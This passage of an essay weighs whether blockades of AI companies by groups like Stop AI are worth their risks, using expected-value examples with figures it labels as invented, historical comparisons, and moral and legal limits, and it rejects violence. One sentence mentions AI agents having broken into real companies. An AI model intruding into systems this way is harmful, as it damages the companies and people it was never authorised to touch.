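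*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposed a way to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks that increasing something would be bad, and that reducing it would be bad too, should explain why the present amount happens to be best. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to people who oppose raising human intelligence but would also hate to see it fall.

Many critics of blockades pass the reversal test easily, because they want fewer blockades, ideally none. The test is harder for someone who thinks a larger popular movement would damage AI safety but doesn't want PauseAI to close. That person needs to explain why the movement is already about the right size. One possible reason is the risk of permanently losing one political party's support, since Bostrom and Ord accept that the costs or risks of a transition can justify leaving things alone. Supporters of disruption should take the test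 too, by saying whether they would welcome ten times as many blockades.

A bias towards inaction may be common in AI safety. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI risk, told Transformer that people in the field avoid most things "unless there's absolute concrete proof" that they will work. Private lobbying doesn't meet that standard either, and people who chose it because it looked best are as exposed to the optimizer's curse as people who chose protest for the same reason.

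Some critics also have something to lose. An employee of an AI developer has a salary, shares and colleagues to consider, and a researcher at an institute may depend on officials who would rather not deal with protesters. Such people can sincerely come to see things as their employer does. In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, a former Google employee recalled feeling much more positive about advertising after joining the company, and slowly becoming cynical again after leaving. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US complains that some people in AI safety still regard certain AI companies as the "good guys".

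Some insiders have noticed the problem. Transformer describes a survey of 17 AI safety experts. In it, Daniel Filan of METR, which evaluates AI models, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong. Richard Ngo said in the same survey that outsiders find it hard to trust people's stated motives when those motives lead to the same results as deliberately seeking power.

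Activists have interests too, since a campaign can provide friends, status and sometimes an income, and admitting that a blockade failed may mean admitting that a friend went to jail for nothing. These interests are a reason to check activists' arguments, but they don't make the arguments wrong. Opinions that go against a person's interests deserve extra weight, such as those of an AI developer's employee who thinks a blockade helped, or a blockader who has been to jail and thinks it didn't.

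## Working out whether a disruptive protest is worth it

Suppose 20 people who fear advanced AI have enough time and money for one protest. They could sit in front of an AI company's entrance until police remove them or, with the same effort, hold a permitted march past the building. All figures in this example are invented to illustrate how to reason about the choice and are not estimates of what real protests achieve.

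One way to choose is to compare expected values. An expected value is the average result the group would get if it could make the same choice many times:

expected value = (chance of benefit × size of benefit) − (chance of backfire × size of backfire) − cost

The group scores outcomes in points and subtracts 1 point for the effort of either protest. Members guess that the blockade has a 20% chance of helping the cause by 10 points, for example by prompting hearings on a pause. They think it has a 10% chance of harming the cause by 15 points, perhaps because legislators stop meeting anyone who worries about AI. Otherwise, they expect little to change.

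0.20 × 10 − 0.10 × 15 − 1 = −0.5

On these figures the group should not blockade. But if the chance of backfire is 5%, the answer changes:

0.20 × 10 − 0.05 × 15 − 1 = +0.25

The blockade is worth it only if the chance of backfire is below about 6.7%. No existing study lets us distinguish a 5% chance from a 10% one. To do that by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need the outcomes of about 240 similar blockades. In *Do protests work?*, Michael Dickens's estimates of the chance that a protest does harm ranged from almost zero to 20%, depending on which studies he pooled, and those studies covered mass protests, not blockades.

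Members who can't decide between 5% and 10% could use the midpoint, which gives −0.125. But a result that close to zero shouldn't settle the matter, because a small change in any of the guesses would reverse it.

### Comparing the blockade with the march

If the group rejects the blockade, it will probably do something else, so it also needs to estimate the value of the march. Suppose the march has a 25% chance of a 6-point benefit and a 2% chance of a 5-point backfire. Its expected value is 1.5 − 0.1 − 1, or +0.4. The blockade is better than the march only if its chance of backfire is below 4%. Between 4% and 6.7%, the blockade is better than doing nothing but worse than the march.

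A supporter of disruption might object that reporters will ignore the march. If the march has only a 10% chance of a benefit, its value falls to −0.5 and the blockade looks better. A critic might reply that the blockade takes more effort because it can lead to a trial. Subtracting another point for the court case lowers the blockade's value from +0.25 to −0.75.

People have tried to make estimates like this for real campaigns. According to *Initial research on social movements and protest*, preliminary work suggested that Extinction Rebellion had prevented 16 tons of greenhouse gas emissions per pound spent, 12 times as much as a leading climate charity, the Clean Air Task Force. The researchers called this far from conclusive. Social Change Lab's range for Extinction Rebellion is 0.1 to 71 tonnes per pound, which is between about a thirteenth of the charity's figure and about 50 times that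 figure.

### Using evidence from other causes

The group's guesses should start from what happened in similar cases. *When Are Social Protests Effective?* (2023) recommends asking what kind of action a study covers, which audience the action affects and which outcome the researchers measured. Its review concludes that nonviolent protests mobilise sympathisers, while more disruptive ones can persuade resistant people to support a change in policy. Dickens thought the review relied on weaker evidence than Social Change Lab's did, but its three questions are useful for choosing which cases to compare.

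| Past cases | How they resemble the fictional blockade | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Lunch-counter sit-ins, 1960 | Nonviolent obstruction of a business | The injustice was visible, and conceding was cheap |
| Just Stop Oil's depot blockades, 2022 | An industry target and a demand for government action | The public already accepted that the problem was real |
| Stop AI's blockades, 2024–25 | The same tactic, an AI company and an unfamiliar danger | There were few of them, and Stop AI demanded a permanent ban |

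Stop AI's blockades are the closest match, but a few cases can't establish a success rate. Even if ten blockades had all failed, the true success rate could be as high as 26%, since at that rate ten failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. The group should therefore also look at less similar cases.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) covers a wider set of AI disputes, including Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike. It credits the 2023 open letter with prompting discussion of regulation and safety audits, though not a pause. Residents of Peculiar, Missouri, had more success in October 2024, when the city's aldermen removed data centres from its permitted land uses. But a vote on land use is weak evidence of what a blockade can achieve. The paper also describes a contract that bars the technology companies from halting services because of a boycott. Companies and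 their customers can prepare for pressure, so tactics that once worked may work less well now.

After choosing its comparisons, the group should become less certain for each important difference between those cases and its own. Suppose it starts from climate blockades and thinks the chance of backfire is 2%, 5% or 8%, each equally likely. The average is 5%. AI is less familiar to the public and experts disagree more about the danger, so the group widens the possibilities to 1%, 5% and 25%. The average is now about 10%, which makes the blockade's expected value negative again. The average rose because a small chance has much more room to go up than down. A small chance of a benefit can rise in the same way, so wider uncertainty isn't always a reason for caution.

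People also disagree about which differences matter. *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* quotes a critic who compares blockading an AI company over the risk of extinction to holding an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-nineteenth century, before scientists had reached a consensus on climate change. The comparison is weaker now that AI agents have broken into real companies, though those break-ins are still very far from extinction.

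A PauseAI supporter argues in *Explaining the joke* that experiments on protests against Donald Trump may not apply to AI, because opinion about Trump is highly polarised, while support for action on AI risk is broad but lukewarm. This is a fair reason to give those experiments less weight. But extreme tactics also reduced support in the same researchers' experiments on other causes, so polarisation can't fully explain the effect.

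Finally, because its members chose to be there, the group should shift their estimates towards what is normal for similar protests. If the correction cuts the chance of a benefit from 20% to 15%, the blockade's value falls to −0.25 even with a 5% chance of backfire. The group should also ask a few people who declined to join for their estimates.

### The argument from desperation

Some people think these calculations are too cautious when everyone's life is at stake. They argue that if disaster is almost certain, a risky protest can't make things much worse.

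Estimates of the danger vary widely. The philosopher Émile Torres cites Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1-in-10 chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate of a more than 95% chance of human extinction. Stop AI put the chance of extinction from AGI above 99% in its 2024 press release.

To see why the estimate matters, suppose a successful blockade removes a tenth of the danger, while a backfire destroys 15% of humanity's chance of avoiding disaster. The chances of these outcomes are still 20% and 10%, and the group ignores its own time and money. Here are the results in percentage points of humanity's chance of survival:

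| Chance of disaster | Gain if the blockade works | Loss if it backfires | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 13.5 | −1.15 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 7.5 | +0.25 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.15 | +1.97 |

The blockade looks reckless if the risk is 10%, slightly worthwhile at 50% and excellent at 99%. It breaks even at about 43%. The same press release cited expert surveys with risk estimates of 14% and 30%, and the expected change is negative at both. Someone who accepted the table would therefore reject the blockade based on the surveys but support it based on Stop AI's own claim.

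A sympathetic reader told Stop AI that only a fringe minority, even among people worried about AI, believed the 99% figure. The organiser who posted the press release had already explained that the figure was about the long run, over which repeated chances of failure would add up, and that it made no sense to expect AGI within a year. But a disaster that is certain only in the long run leaves time to try other things first, so it doesn't justify desperate action now.

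The table also assumes that a blockade could remove a tenth of the danger however likely disaster is. This is hard to believe when the chance of disaster is 99%. A disaster that likely is presumably very hard to prevent, because many companies and governments would all have to stop.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, despite being one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. He argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He thinks only a ban that applied everywhere could work, and that desperation doesn't make an ineffective act effective. He is arguing against violence, and his argument is weaker against a blockade because a blockade might build support for the ban he wants.

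The group could instead assume that a protest multiplies the odds of survival (the chance of survival divided by the chance of disaster). A successful blockade would multiply them by 1.5 and a backfire by 0.54, which gives the original gain of 10 points and loss of 15 when disaster is 50% likely. The march's multipliers, chosen in the same way, are 1.27 and 0.82.

| Chance of disaster | Expected change from the blockade | Expected change from the march |
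|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | +0.45 |
| 50% | +0.50 | +1.40 |
| 99% | +0.05 | +0.06 |

At 99%, the blockade is almost as good as the march, so desperation does help the case for it. But the march is still slightly better, and both protests achieve very little by then. The argument from desperation therefore depends on believing that a blockade can greatly reduce a danger that almost nothing can stop.

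A related mistake is to assume that a plan will work because everyone is doomed if it doesn't. People usually make more than one such assumption in the same plan. If a plan needs three independent strokes of luck, each with a 20% chance, it will succeed less than 1% of the time.

Even when the outlook is very bad, a backfire can also destroy better opportunities later. *Go Mobilize*, Harrison's study of GM crops, concluded that trigger events had been crucial in turning Europe towards regulation, and left open whether AI would have its own. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a serious AI accident next year makes governments willing to act, and that a respected campaign would then be worth 40 points. The chance to use that campaign's influence is worth 12 points today. A backfire that ruined the campaign's reputation would lose those 12 points and another 3 for bad headlines, which together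 make up the 15-point loss. A group that counted only the bad headlines would value the blockade at +0.7 instead of −0.5.

### Learning before taking bigger risks

Information is worth gathering only if it could change the decision. If the march is worth +0.4, the group doesn't need to find out whether the blockade's chance of backfiring is 5% or 10%, because it should march either way. But suppose the chance could be either 1% or 10%, with equal probability. At 1%, the blockade would be worth +0.85, more than twice as much as the march. If the group could find out first, it would blockade at 1% and march at 10%, averaging about 0.63 points per protest instead of 0.4, a gain of more than 2 points over ten protests.

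The group would learn little about that chance from trying a small blockade. A single blockade without a backfire would raise the probability that the safer figure is right from 50% to only 52%, and ten in a row would raise it to 72%. Small trials are much more useful for learning about things that happen at every protest. After one or two, the group could see whether reporters explained its demand, whether newcomers joined, and whether moderate organisations found officials less willing to meet them.

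The group could also poll the public before and after the protest, with a similar city as a comparison. But it would need about 1,600 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change, and few small groups can afford that. A critic pointed out in a discussion of *Protest movements* that even with a comparison group, respondents might still feel pressure to give the expected answer. Social Change Lab gives its own polls of this kind its lowest weighting. A poll could reveal a large change in opinion, but it could miss a small one, so it can't show that a small blockade did no harm.

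Organizers can also show the plan to critics beforehand, which is cheaper. A moderate campaigner may know of a bill that the blockade would endanger. Someone who has never thought about AI safety can say what the leaflet seems to mean. A reader recommended this test to Stop AI after seeing its press release.

Before anyone is arrested, members should also write down their predictions and agree on what would make them stop. For example, they might agree to give up blockades if most news reports of the first two leave out their demand, or if two allied groups report losing support because of the blockades. An outsider, not the people who were arrested, should judge whether either condition has been met.

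A stopping rule can't undo a harsh new law or restore a reputation for orderly protest. That is a reason to try the march first, since moving from a march to a blockade will be easier than the reverse. But if the group has only three years to win a pause, six months of marches will use up a sixth of that time.

### Moral and legal limits

Campaigners should rule out some actions however favourable the calculation looks. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz condemns the attack on Sam Altman's home and says that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective", though he also thinks it is ineffective. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) also rejects intimidation and harassment. This matters for blockades, because sitting in front of an office is very different from surrounding a frightened employee or following her home.

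The fictional group should rule out violence, threats and blocked emergency exits before it calculates anything, rather than treat them as costs in the formula, because almost any harm can look small next to extinction. Someone who thinks an act lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.0001 percentage points could claim that it saves 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive, and use that number to excuse a serious assault. The number would probably be wrong, but even a correct one wouldn't justify the assault. The group should also make sure that everyone who risks arrest understands the possible consequences.

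Legal limits are more disputed. PauseAI requires its protests to stay within the law, so its organisers can hold a march but not a blockade. People who accept civil disobedience still need a reason to break a particular law. The students who sat at whites-only lunch counters were defying the rule they opposed. People who block an AI company's door usually don't object to trespass laws, so they need to justify breaking a reasonable law to protest about something else.

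One justification is that civil disobedience can be right whatever its results. Henry David Thoreau spent a night in jail in 1846 because he refused to pay tax to a government that permitted slavery. His point was that he shouldn't support a wrong, so he didn't need to show that his refusal would free anyone. On this view, a person who believes that a company is risking everyone's life may refuse to carry on as normal, even if the company will probably ignore the protest. Roger Hallam defends disruption in a similar way.

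This view explains why ethics can't be only calculation, but it fits refusing to take part in a wrong better than obstructing other people. An engineer who resigns from an AI company withdraws only her own work, while blockaders impose a burden on employees and may damage other campaigners' reputations. The protesters' sincerity doesn't cancel those people's moral claims. A duty to resist also rarely requires one particular tactic, so a person could fulfil it by marching. And blockaders who plan to plead necessity in court, as Stop AI did, can't say that results are irrelevant, because that defence depends on them.
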